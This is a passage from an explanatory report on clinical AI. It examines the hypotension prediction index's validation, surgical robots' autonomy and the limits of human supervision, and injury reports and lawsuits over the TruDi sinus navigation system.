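| Total | 100 | 900 |

The alarm catches 80% of the events, and 780 of the 900 non-events (87%) trigger no false alarm. Of its 200 alarms, 80 are correct, a positive predictive value of 40%. The developers' rule would remove the 120 non-events with a pressure of 75 or lower, which account for all the false alarms. The alarm would still catch 80% of the events, but its specificity and positive predictive value would both rise to 100%, and the area under the curve would rise from 0.83 to 0.90. The alarm itself would be unchanged, and all 120 false alarms would still occur in theatre.

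The example also shows why any test of the index needs a comparison with the current pressure. A complicated algorithm could get a perfect specificity on the reduced data by learning only that readings below 75 are always events. Even on the full data, a good score wouldn't be enough to justify buying the algorithm. If it caught 82 events with 115 false alarms, it would catch two more events and give five fewer false alarms than the plain alarm, which is already available to the anaesthetist.

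Hatib and colleagues had instead compared the index with the change in pressure over about three minutes, which is a poor predictor. Of the eight later validation studies that Enevoldsen and Vistisen examined, only one compared the index with the current pressure. In that study, which Vistisen co-wrote, the index did much better, with an area under the curve of 0.926 against 0.807. But the methods section didn't describe the choice of readings in enough detail to rule out the same bias. Another study avoided the biased selection and found an area of only 0.768 for the index, though it included just 77 episodes of hypotension.

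Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index with pressure thresholds in 100 patients and found no advantage for the index. Edwards, however, states in *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* that the index predicts hypotension better than mean arterial pressure does, citing a retrospective study from two centres.

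### The developers' reply

Davies and colleagues answered the criticism in 2024 by analysing the pooled data first with the original method and then with a forward method, which starts from each reading and checks whether hypotension follows. Five of the 14 authors, including Hatib, worked for Edwards. An editorial by Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022), *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care*, had called for the forward method because it matches the order in which clinicians receive information. The table gives the area under the curve for readings from arterial catheters.

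| Time ahead | Index, original method | Index, forward method | Current pressure, forward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

The original method had slightly inflated the index's score. Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately, and on these figures it does, but current blood pressure predicts it at least as well. That comparison matters most to a hospital, and the team that reported it had every reason to hope for a different result.

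Davies and colleagues give several arguments for using the index anyway. They say it doesn't merely copy the pressure, because none of its 23 features is the pressure itself, and at 75 mmHg the score can be anywhere from 7 to 98. In their data, pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The rest could contain useful information, but if so, it didn't improve the overall ranking of readings.

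They also call the pressure's success a statistical artefact, because any slowly changing quantity predicts its own future. Heart rate, for example, predicted its own low values with an area under the curve of 0.97. That explains why pressure predicts hypotension well, but it is no reason to disregard pressure, because an anaesthetist needs a reliable warning whatever its source.

Their more practical objection is that treating patients at every pressure alarm would give many of them drugs they didn't need. The best cut-off in their data was 72 mmHg, but only 18% of readings of 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. However, an alarm set at 72 would also sound at 67, where hypotension is presumably more likely, so more than 18% of its alarms would be correct. A fair test would set both alarms to catch the same share of episodes and then compare how many false alarms each produced.

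Davies and colleagues found fewer misclassified readings with the index at particular cut-offs. The net improvement was 7.6% if missed episodes and false alarms count equally, and 45% if avoiding false alarms counts ten times as much. This is the paper's best argument for the index, although it depends on the cut-offs and that weighting. The finding is worth testing on new patients, by a group without ties to Edwards.

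### What the anaesthetist can check

An anaesthetist can compare the score with the current pressure and its recent trend, both shown on the monitor. If the score is 90 while the pressure is steady at 85 mmHg, the anaesthetist can look for a cause, such as bleeding or a recent dose of anaesthetic, before treating. There are usually a few minutes to do this.

The score also depends on the shape of the wave. A blocked or kinked catheter can flatten the wave, and flushing the line interrupts it. Davies and colleagues' software rejected between 1% and 2% of the data as unreliable for reasons like these. An anaesthetist who sees a distorted wave should distrust the score until the line is working again.

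The secondary measurements are useful for choosing a treatment, but they are a weak check on the alarm. High stroke volume variation suggests that fluid might help if the pressure falls, but it doesn't suggest that a fall is coming. These measurements also come from the same wave as the index, so a faulty signal can make them all wrong. To question the prediction, the anaesthetist can take a separate pressure reading with an arm cuff and ask the surgeon whether the patient is bleeding, but neither shows which of the 23 features raised the score.

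### When treatment hides a false alarm

Checking the alarms afterwards is harder because the anaesthetist's response changes the outcome. Suppose the index gives 100 alarms, and hypotension would follow 40 of them if nobody intervened. The anaesthetist treats all 100 patients and prevents 30 of the 40 episodes, so hypotension follows only ten alarms. Of the other 90 alarms, 30 were correct and 60 were false, but nobody can tell from the records which were which.

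Depending on their opinion of the index, readers could count all 90 as false alarms or as prevented episodes. An anaesthetist who treats every alarm will see very little hypotension afterwards, even if most alarms are false, and so may trust the index too much.

The unnecessary treatments can cause harm. Besides the high blood pressure in Tsoumpa and colleagues' trial, *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of aortic surgery, found more episodes of blood pressure above 90 and 100 mmHg in patients whose treatment was guided by the index.

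Davies and colleagues point out that treatment makes the index look less accurate than it is. They had no record of treatments, so they assumed one had been given whenever a pressure below 75 mmHg rose by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in two minutes. Some of those rises may have been natural, and the rule would miss a drug that worked slowly, but their results were similar without the correction. Treatment also makes a plain pressure alarm look less accurate, because anaesthetists treat low pressure when they see it.

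Control groups with a hidden index provide cleaner data. According to the protocol for Maheshwari and colleagues' trial, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, the monitor recorded the index for every patient, including those whose anaesthetists couldn't see it. Researchers can use such recordings to see what follows an alarm that nobody acted on, although the anaesthetists still responded to blood pressure itself.

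A trial could randomise individual alarms, so that the monitor displays some and silently records the rest. Anaesthetists would still treat low pressure as usual. Researchers could measure how often hypotension follows a silent alarm, when no early treatment is prompted, and compare that with how often it follows a displayed alarm to estimate how much hypotension the displayed alarms prevent. They could also run a plain pressure alarm on the same patients and compare the two systems on the three measures that Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) used in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*: the time between alarm and event, the share of alarms that are real, and the share of episodes missed.

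## Surgical robots that plan and correct their own steps

A surgeon who doubts what a robot is about to do has to stop it in time, whereas an anaesthetist who doubts a blood-pressure alarm can decline to treat. The difficulty of stopping the robot depends on how much it does between human commands. Engineers describe this with a scale of autonomy adapted from self-driving cars.

### What the human does at each level

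Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, use a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Steers everything |
| 1 | Guides or restrains those movements | Steers throughout |
| 2 | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and watches |
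| 3 | Proposes plans and carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan, then watches |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most surgical robots in hospitals are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. Surgeons used the best-known one, the da Vinci, in about 3.15 million operations in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement of the instruments.

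Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots cleared in the US between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 (86%), including the da Vinci, at level 1, the lowest on their version of the scale. Four were at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The level 3 robots mill bone for joint implants, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

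Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at level 3, while the review *Surgery 4.0* puts such robots at level 4, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. An international technical report, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises, instead separates four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With the bone-milling robot, the software generates a plan and the robot executes it, while the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cutting tool.

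Bone suits this arrangement because it keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fits during the operation. Bowel, however, moves as the patient breathes and changes shape as it is stitched.

### How STAR stitches moving bowel

Saeidi and colleagues built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to join two cut ends of bowel. The join has to be tight, because a leak can spill the contents of the bowel into the abdomen. One robot arm holds a motorised stitching tool and another holds a camera. The camera tracks fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue and measures the tissue's surface in three dimensions. STAR then works as follows:

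1. A neural network uses the last two seconds of marker positions to judge whether the tissue is moving or at rest between breaths. It was right in 90% of a sample of images from live pigs.
2. When the tissue is at rest, STAR drafts two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue.
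3. The operator chooses and approves a plan.
4. STAR places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
5. STAR measures the tissue again. If it has shifted by more than 3 millimetres, STAR prompts the operator to start and approve a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one.

STAR does most of the sewing, but it doesn't detect when a stitch has missed one of the two layers of tissue, which is the most important thing to check. The operator has to notice the miss on a screen, adjust the tool's position by a few millimetres and repeat the stitch.

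On synthetic bowel, STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. It needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, while surgeons needed 0.44 with a da Vinci and 1.03 with hand-held instruments. It also spaced its stitches more evenly, but it took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for surgeons using the da Vinci.

The team then operated on live pigs and examined the joins a week later.

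| | STAR (four pigs) | Surgeon with hand-held instruments (one pig) |
|---|---|---|
| Stitches right at the first attempt | 57 of 86 (66%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Average time | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Pressure the join withstood, in psi (test stopped at 1.2) | 0.12, 0.23, 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.2 |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. This is hard to accept because, by their own figures, two of STAR's four joins gave way at a fifth or less of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. With only one pig for comparison, we can't tell how often a surgeon's joins would also fail at such low pressure.

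STAR also had less autonomy in the pigs than on synthetic bowel. To protect the animals, the team had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve firing the needle. They also reduced the number of plans to choose from and lowered the speed limits. Planning and supervision took about 19 of the 62 minutes.

### Instructions in words

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by imitation instead of programming each stage. Their system controls a da Vinci robot and needs no markers on the tissue. It has two neural networks, called policies, which turn what the robot senses into what it does next.

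According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the research on an AI news site, the high-level policy processes the five most recent camera frames every three seconds. It then outputs a task instruction, such as "grab gallbladder", a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag showing whether a correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise. It combines that instruction with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of movement.

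To teach the robot to recover, people deliberately put it in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated the way out. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows one recovery in which the clip applier aims at both of the gallbladder's tubes at once and the high-level policy redirects it to one. According to The Robot Report, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

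Instructions in words make it easier for the surgeon to object in time because they show what the robot is about to do, but they don't show whether it has identified the anatomy correctly. One instruction in the training data, "place second clip on left tube", identifies the tube by its position, so it would sound equally correct if the tube on the left were the common bile duct.

The team trained the system on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders and tested it on eight others, all outside the body. The robot completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting the two tubes on all eight gallbladders without anyone correcting it. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41%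 longer.

That headline is exaggerated. The robot performed only part of a gallbladder removal, and it paused for people to load clips and change tools. The tests involved no breathing or real bleeding, although the robot still worked when the team used red dye to imitate blood.

The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time, correctly flagged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and chose the right correction 70% of the time. It makes a decision every three seconds, so 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag a minute. Most of these errors were probably harmless because the policy decides again three seconds later, but that doesn't help if the robot has already made a cut.

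### What eight successes in eight can show

Suppose the robot's true failure rate is f. The chance that it completes eight independent procedures in a row is (1 − f)⁸. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

A robot that fails in 31% of procedures would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score in this test, so 31% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Counting the 136 successful steps (17 on each of eight gallbladders) instead of the eight procedures doesn't make the evidence stronger. With no failures in 136 steps, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.2% per step, even if the steps are independent. A robot that failed at that rate would fail in 1 − 0.978¹⁷, or about 31%, of 17-step procedures, which is the same upper bound that eight procedures without a failure give.

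| Procedures without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 1,000 | 0.3% |

The last row is roughly the rate at which surgeons cause major bile duct injuries. All four rows are valid only if future cases resemble the test cases, which is doubtful when the test cases are healthy pig organs on a bench.

### Live animals in 2026

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported on a robot that had learned to remove a live rabbit's appendix. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. Two general-purpose robot arms then operated on four other rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

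The robot completed the removal in three of the four rabbits, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds. The surgeon did not touch them from the first grasp to the cut. In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward position when the robot took over. A safety program stopped the arm before it reached any tissue, and the surgeons finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the learned policy, but a failure of either would matter to a patient. With one failure in four, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the whole system's failure rate is 75%.

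The surgeon still decided when each phase of the operation began. The policy's actions depend on which of four phases the operation has reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. A vision program was supposed to identify the phase, but its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time in the live rabbits, so the surgeon pressed a key to start each one. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the program had typically switched to the cutting phase within about 11 seconds because the images differed from those it had been trained on.

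The study also shows that validating such robots on recordings can lead developers to choose a dangerous design. The team compared 31 designs in a simulator and counted how often the robot strained the port, the tube through which an instrument enters the body. The design with the lowest error on recordings was one of the most dangerous. When the team let more of the image network adapt during training, the robot's average error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which it strained the port too far rose from 6% to 69%.

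Other surgical robots reported in 2026 differ in how much they do on their own. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that humanoid robots controlled by surgeons removed gallbladders from live pigs. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that moved the camera by itself during complete soft-tissue operations while the surgeon did the surgery. The surgeon reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. Camera control is a sensible job to automate first because a surgeon can see a bad angle immediately and correct it before it does harm.

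None of these experiments involved human patients. The closest systems in current practice, such as the bone-milling robots, follow a plan the surgeon has approved beforehand.

### Whether a supervising surgeon makes the robot safe

Every participant in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, a 2026 interview study, expected the surgeon to be in the room even if a robot did the work. Current robots at autonomy levels 2 and 3 also rely on the surgeon's presence. Lee and colleagues write that having the surgeon review and decide on automated actions reduces risk in these systems, but may not be enough at higher levels.

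A supervisor can prevent an injury only if

time to notice the error + time to take over < time until the injury

If an instrument is 10 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it at 2 millimetres a second, the surgeon has five seconds to stop it. At 50 millimetres a second, the speed limit of the rabbit robot's controller, the surgeon has a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to react.

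The error is hard to notice for someone who is only watching. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring. Surgeons at a da Vinci console also can't clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or the rest of the team, according to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, a survey of 152 gynaecological cancer specialists and trainees, 32% agreed that robotic surgery had made them less aware of what was happening than keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments.

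Experience may not make surgeons quicker to step in when a robot errs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot and intervened when they thought it was failing. Experienced users intervened later than novices, closer to the point of failure, because they gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck beside a wall. But a surgeon who has watched a surgical robot correct itself six times in every procedure will probably learn to wait too, and may wait too long when it is about to cut the wrong tube.

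Most evidence on takeover times comes from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with a demanding secondary task. The gallbladder robot generates about two seconds of movement at once, so it could finish that movement before an average driver would have taken over.

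Levendovics and colleagues turned a da Vinci surgical console into a driving simulator and had 15 volunteers type text messages while the car drove itself. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, who in some runs was safely on the pavement. This setup tests the worst case for supervision, in which the supervisor is not looking at all. A similar experiment with surgeons watching a robot operate would be more useful.

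Surgeons have some advantages over these drivers. They would usually be watching already, and pressing a pedal to stop the robot takes less time than using a steering wheel. Stopping a robot inside the abdomen is also often safer than stopping a car on a motorway.

But a robot may stop at a bad moment, with a needle halfway through the bowel, a clip half closed or a vessel bleeding. Before moving anything, the surgeon has to work out what the robot was doing, how hard it is pulling on the tissue and where each instrument is. The fourth rabbit shows that an awkward starting position can also make a handover from surgeon to robot fail.

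How a robot returns control to the surgeon also matters. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) tested a steering wheel that used haptic feedback to return control to the driver gradually. The wheel reduced the average takeover time from about 8 seconds to 4.4. A similar design might work on a surgical console, although sharing control for several seconds could be dangerous while the robot is holding a bleeding vessel.

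The best evidence for supervision comes from STAR, whose operator made 29 corrections over 86 stitches in live pigs. This worked because the robot moved slowly, paused between stitches and made errors that the operator could see and repair. Even so, two of the joins turned out to be weak. Supervision is much less convincing for a quick and permanent action such as cutting a duct, especially if the surgeon has misidentified the duct too.

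To measure this, researchers could program a robot to make occasional errors in a simulator without warning the supervising surgeons. The researchers could then record how many errors the surgeons noticed, how long they took to intervene and how much damage the robot did first. The STAR, gallbladder and rabbit studies didn't include such a test.

### Limits that work without the surgeon

Engineers can also build in limits that act faster than a person. One is a forbidden region, a part of the body that instruments are blocked from entering. If the tip reaches the boundary, the robot stops or pushes back. This is reliable only if the boundary is in the right place. STAR's operator had to shift the tool by 3.9 millimetres on average, and once by 8.2, so a boundary around a nearby vessel would have needed a margin at least that wide. In a small space, such a margin could make the operation impossible.

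The program that draws the boundary must first find the structure. A forbidden region based on the early pituitary program's outlines of the carotid would have left 86% of the artery unprotected, and the robot would have treated that part as safe to enter.

A force limit stops the robot when an instrument pushes or pulls too hard, which helps prevent tearing and doesn't require a map of the anatomy. But the robot has to measure force at the instrument's tip, and Saeidi and colleagues list this among the difficulties of keyhole surgery, where the tools bend and press against the ports. They limited STAR's speed partly to keep these forces low. A force limit also won't reliably stop the robot from cutting the wrong duct, since doing so may not take unusual force.

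The rabbit robot had several limits based mainly on its own position sensors. It would stop if an instrument's shaft moved more than 5 millimetres away from the port's pivot point, and the largest error under the robot's control was 0.84 millimetres. The cutting current came on only if the policy's signal was strong enough, the policy requested it twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's safety switch allowed it. Unfamiliar images can't disable these checks because they don't depend on the camera, but this also means they can't recognise anatomy. If the jaws closed on the wrong tissue, the robot could pass every automatic check, and only the operator's switch could prevent the burn.

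A runtime monitor tries to detect while the robot is working that the task is likely to fail. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested one on a research version of the da Vinci that pulls meat into a target shape. Five neural networks each propose the next movement, and the robot follows their average. The monitor measures how much they disagree:

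disagreement = average squared distance between each proposed position and the mean position

It does the same for rotation. The monitor decides whether to request a human based on how the disagreement changes from one step to the next, because that change predicted failure well and the amount of disagreement did not. It can make the request at the start of a movement, when the human still has time to respond.

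Without this help, the robot succeeded in all 20 familiar cases but in only one of 15 unfamiliar ones, which included poor grasps and unusual tissue shapes. Thompson and colleagues then ran 40 trials on chicken and beef, and the robot would have failed in 21 of them without help.

| What the monitor tracked | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 2 | 4 of 19 |
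| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 2 | 8 of 19 |
| Both | 20 of 21 | 1 | 9 of 19 |

Thompson and colleagues report a success rate of 95% with the monitor, compared with 47.5% without it. The counts for position match the 95% figure, but they also show that a human finished 23 of the 40 tasks and the robot succeeded alone in only 15. The monitor is useful because it is good at detecting when the robot needs help, but the result depends on a skilled person being available to take over in more than half of the tasks.

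Checking for disagreement among networks can also miss errors they share. All five networks trained on the same simulated examples and receive the same image of the tissue, after another program has separated it from the background. If that program marks the wrong tissue, the five networks could agree on a dangerous movement and the monitor would not raise an alert. The gallbladder robot has a similar weakness because its correction flag and its choice of task come from the same camera frames. A check that uses a different kind of sensor, such as a Doppler probe, would be less likely to fail when the camera does.

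## Sinus surgery: injury reports after AI was added to a navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It went on sale in the US in 2018, and its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. Since then, the public evidence on its safety has come mostly from injury reports, recalls and two lawsuits. This evidence justifies suspicion but can't show whether the AI hurt anyone.

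### How navigation works

Only thin bone separates the sinuses from the eyes and brain. Surgeons reach the pituitary through the deepest sinus, the sphenoid, passing between the carotid arteries. Swelling, blood or earlier surgery can hide the usual landmarks, so many sinus surgeons use the same kind of image guidance as pituitary surgeons.

The FDA's clearance summary for TruDi's second version, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces, describes how the system works:

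1. The team loads a CT or MRI scan of the patient's head.
2. The surgeon touches reference points on the patient with a probe, and the software lines up the scan with them. Engineers call this step registration.
3. A pad creates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The system uses the current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second.
4. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for movements of the head.
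5. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

### Errors that a landmark check can miss

Registration is never perfect. After aligning the scan, the software can measure how far apart the matched points still are:

registration error = √(sum of the squared distances between matched points / number of points)

The target registration error matters more to the patient. It is the distance between a structure's true position and its position on the aligned scan, for a structure the surgeon did not use in the alignment, such as a carotid artery. The system can't calculate this error during the operation because nobody has touched the artery with the probe.

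The target registration error can be large even when the registration error is small, especially if the reference points are on the face and the artery is deep in the skull. Suppose the scan fits perfectly at the bridge of the nose but is rotated by 2 degrees around that point. The error grows by about 0.035 millimetres for every millimetre of distance from the point. A surgeon would hardly notice the 0.7 millimetre error at a landmark 20 millimetres away. But at an artery 80 millimetres away, the error is 2.8 millimetres, which could be more than the thickness of the bone covering it.

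To check the alignment, the surgeon touches an easily recognised landmark, such as the bridge of the nose or a front tooth, and sees whether the icon appears in the same place on the scan. This tests the alignment only at that spot, and the most convenient landmarks are near the front of the head. A bony ridge inside the sphenoid sinus would be a better test, but the surgeon can't touch it until the sinus is open. Touching a smooth wall shows whether the icon is too deep or too shallow, but not whether it is too far to one side, because one part of the wall looks like the next. If the forehead tracker slips later, the surgeon has to repeat the check.

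TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 millimetres, measured as a root mean square, an average that gives large errors extra weight. If a system only just met this specification and its errors followed a bell curve in every direction, about 8% of readings would be more than 3 millimetres off. TruDi did better in the manufacturer's tests, with an average error of 0.55 millimetres when engineers compared it with a precise robot and 1.2 millimetres in a simulated procedure, according to the FDA summary for the third version (also reproduced by Innolitics). The FDA did not require tests on patients.

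### What the machine learning was said to do

Acclarent (2021) announced two AI features in a press release. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument approaches them. TruPath calculates the shortest route between two points that doesn't cross bone. As described, neither feature calculates the instrument's position, which still depends on registration and magnetic tracking.

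A surgeon would check each part differently. If the tracking or registration is wrong, the icon is in the wrong place, and touching a landmark may reveal the error. If TruSeg mislabels a structure, the icon can be in the right place while the warning comes late or not at all. The surgeon can look for such mistakes on the scan before the operation, when there is no hurry. A bad route from TruPath should also be visible on the scan.

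The warnings depend on both the labels and the tracking. Suppose the system sounds an alarm when an instrument comes within 2 millimetres of a labelled artery, but the icon shows the tip 3 millimetres further from the artery than it really is. The tip could then touch the artery without setting off the alarm, even if TruSeg had labelled the artery perfectly. A surgeon who relied on the alarm might advance the instrument further than one who had no alarm.

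The press release offers little evidence that the AI features were accurate. Acclarent's president praised the system's "consistent accuracy", but that sentence cites a user manual from November 2018, almost three years before the launch. The release's examples of structures that TruSeg labels also don't include the carotid arteries, which are at issue in both lawsuits.

The two FDA summaries don't fill this gap. The agency cleared the second version in January 2020, before the AI launch, and the third in July 2023, after both operations that led to lawsuits. The summary for the third version lists manual editing of the labels and a three-dimensional view of the path among the new features. It doesn't mention machine learning or give any figure for how often the automatic labels are right.

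### The reports and the lawsuits

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compiled the reports the FDA had received about TruDi. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about the three years before Acclarent added AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

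Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to court filings cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). The surgeon was inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, which led to a carotid artery injury. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of procedure in May 2023. She alleges that the AI made the system inconsistent and inaccurate, that Acclarent's president wanted AI as a marketing tool, and that the company ignored the surgeon's warning of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning.

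Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for "only 80% accuracy" in some of the new technology. Even if this is true, the number is hard to interpret. It could mean that one patient in five would have a major structure marked in the wrong place, which would be alarming. It could also be a Dice score of 0.8, close to what the pituitary team achieved for the sella, in which case the errors might be harmless or might leave out part of an artery. Or it could refer to TruPath. A court order keeps the supporting documents private.

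Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi. The FDA summary for the second version does name a different company, Biosense Webster (Israel), as the physical manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to the injuries, and that the reports "do nothing more than indicate" that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. The second claim goes too far, because many of the reports describe a specific malfunction in which the system showed an instrument in the wrong place, though those descriptions may be mistaken.

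Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. Before suing, Ralph asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions and hand over documents so she could find out whether the surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, or the navigation system had caused her injury. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed the order. Justice Walker (2024) wrote in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why she needed this evidence before filing a suit. The appeals court did not consider who was at fault.

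The ruling shows how little a patient may be able to learn about the software. Ralph's lawyer wanted to know who had supplied the AI and whether anyone had made sure that it was not "making predictive guesses" about the anatomy. Acclarent's lawyer offered a sworn statement on who the supplier was and whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI. After the ruling, Ralph had two weeks to decide whether to sue.

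Her lawyer also told the court that, according to the surgeon's records, the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The screen may have shown the instrument in the wrong place, but he could also have misread a correct screen or not been looking at it. Most of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' study of bile duct injuries also finished operating without suspecting a problem, and they had no navigation system that could have misled them.

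The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence against the device than two strokes at unconnected hospitals would be. He was also a consultant to Acclarent, which, according to Reuters, paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi.

### Why 8 and 100 are not rates

The 100 reports in the roughly four years after the launch amount to about nine times as many per year as the eight reports in the three years before it. Telling whether the system became more dangerous would also require the number of operations it was used in, which nobody has published. The numbers of operations in this table are invented, but the report numbers are Reuters' minimum counts.

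| | Before AI | After AI, if use doubled | After AI, if use grew twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (invented) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Reports per 10,000 operations | 8 | 50 | 5 |

The same 100 reports could mean that the rate rose sixfold or fell by more than a third, depending on how much the number of operations grew. The rate would be unchanged if operations had grown 12.5-fold, which would be a large increase but possible for a product that had been on the market for only three years. The earlier period also includes 2020, when hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations because of the pandemic.

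The share of problems that people report can change too. Suppose the number of operations grew from 10,000 to 40,000, and reports rose from 8 to 25 per 10,000 operations. If users reported 5% of malfunctions in the first period and 20% in the second, the system would have become safer after the AI was added, with malfunctions falling from 160 to 125 per 10,000 operations, even though the rate of reports roughly tripled.

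When Acclarent recalled some of the software in 2023, it asked customers to report any problems with the affected equipment, which may have increased reporting. Lawsuits may also prompt reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. But many malfunctions are probably never reported to the agency, so the true number of malfunctions could be far higher than 100 in either period.

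The type of operation may also have changed. The January 2020 clearance extended TruDi's approved use from sinus procedures to surgery at the base of the skull, where an error of a few millimetres can do more damage. If surgeons gradually began using it for these operations, injuries could have increased after 2021 even if the AI did not contribute.

There was only one report of an injury before the AI was added, and chance alone could produce a single report if the expected number were anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. The rise to at least ten is worrying, but we can't estimate its size precisely.

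Other ear, nose and throat navigation systems also malfunction. DeviceClearance's *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, a page on an unofficial site that uses FDA data, lists 1,199 malfunction reports for the whole category. Comparing TruDi with the other systems, over the same years and per operation, would be far more useful than comparing it with its own past record.

Investigating the individual reports would also help, because a problem blamed on the AI may turn out to lie in another part of the product. Reuters found 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. However, Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, and it declined to explain each case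 fully.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may have nothing to do with AI, but a nurse or surgeon who reports a wrong position on a screen may be unable to tell that software caused it.

None of this rules out TruDi as a cause of the injuries. A large increase in reports, many of them describing the same kind of error, is a good reason to investigate. The companies could publish the number of operations.

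### Two recalls of the navigation system

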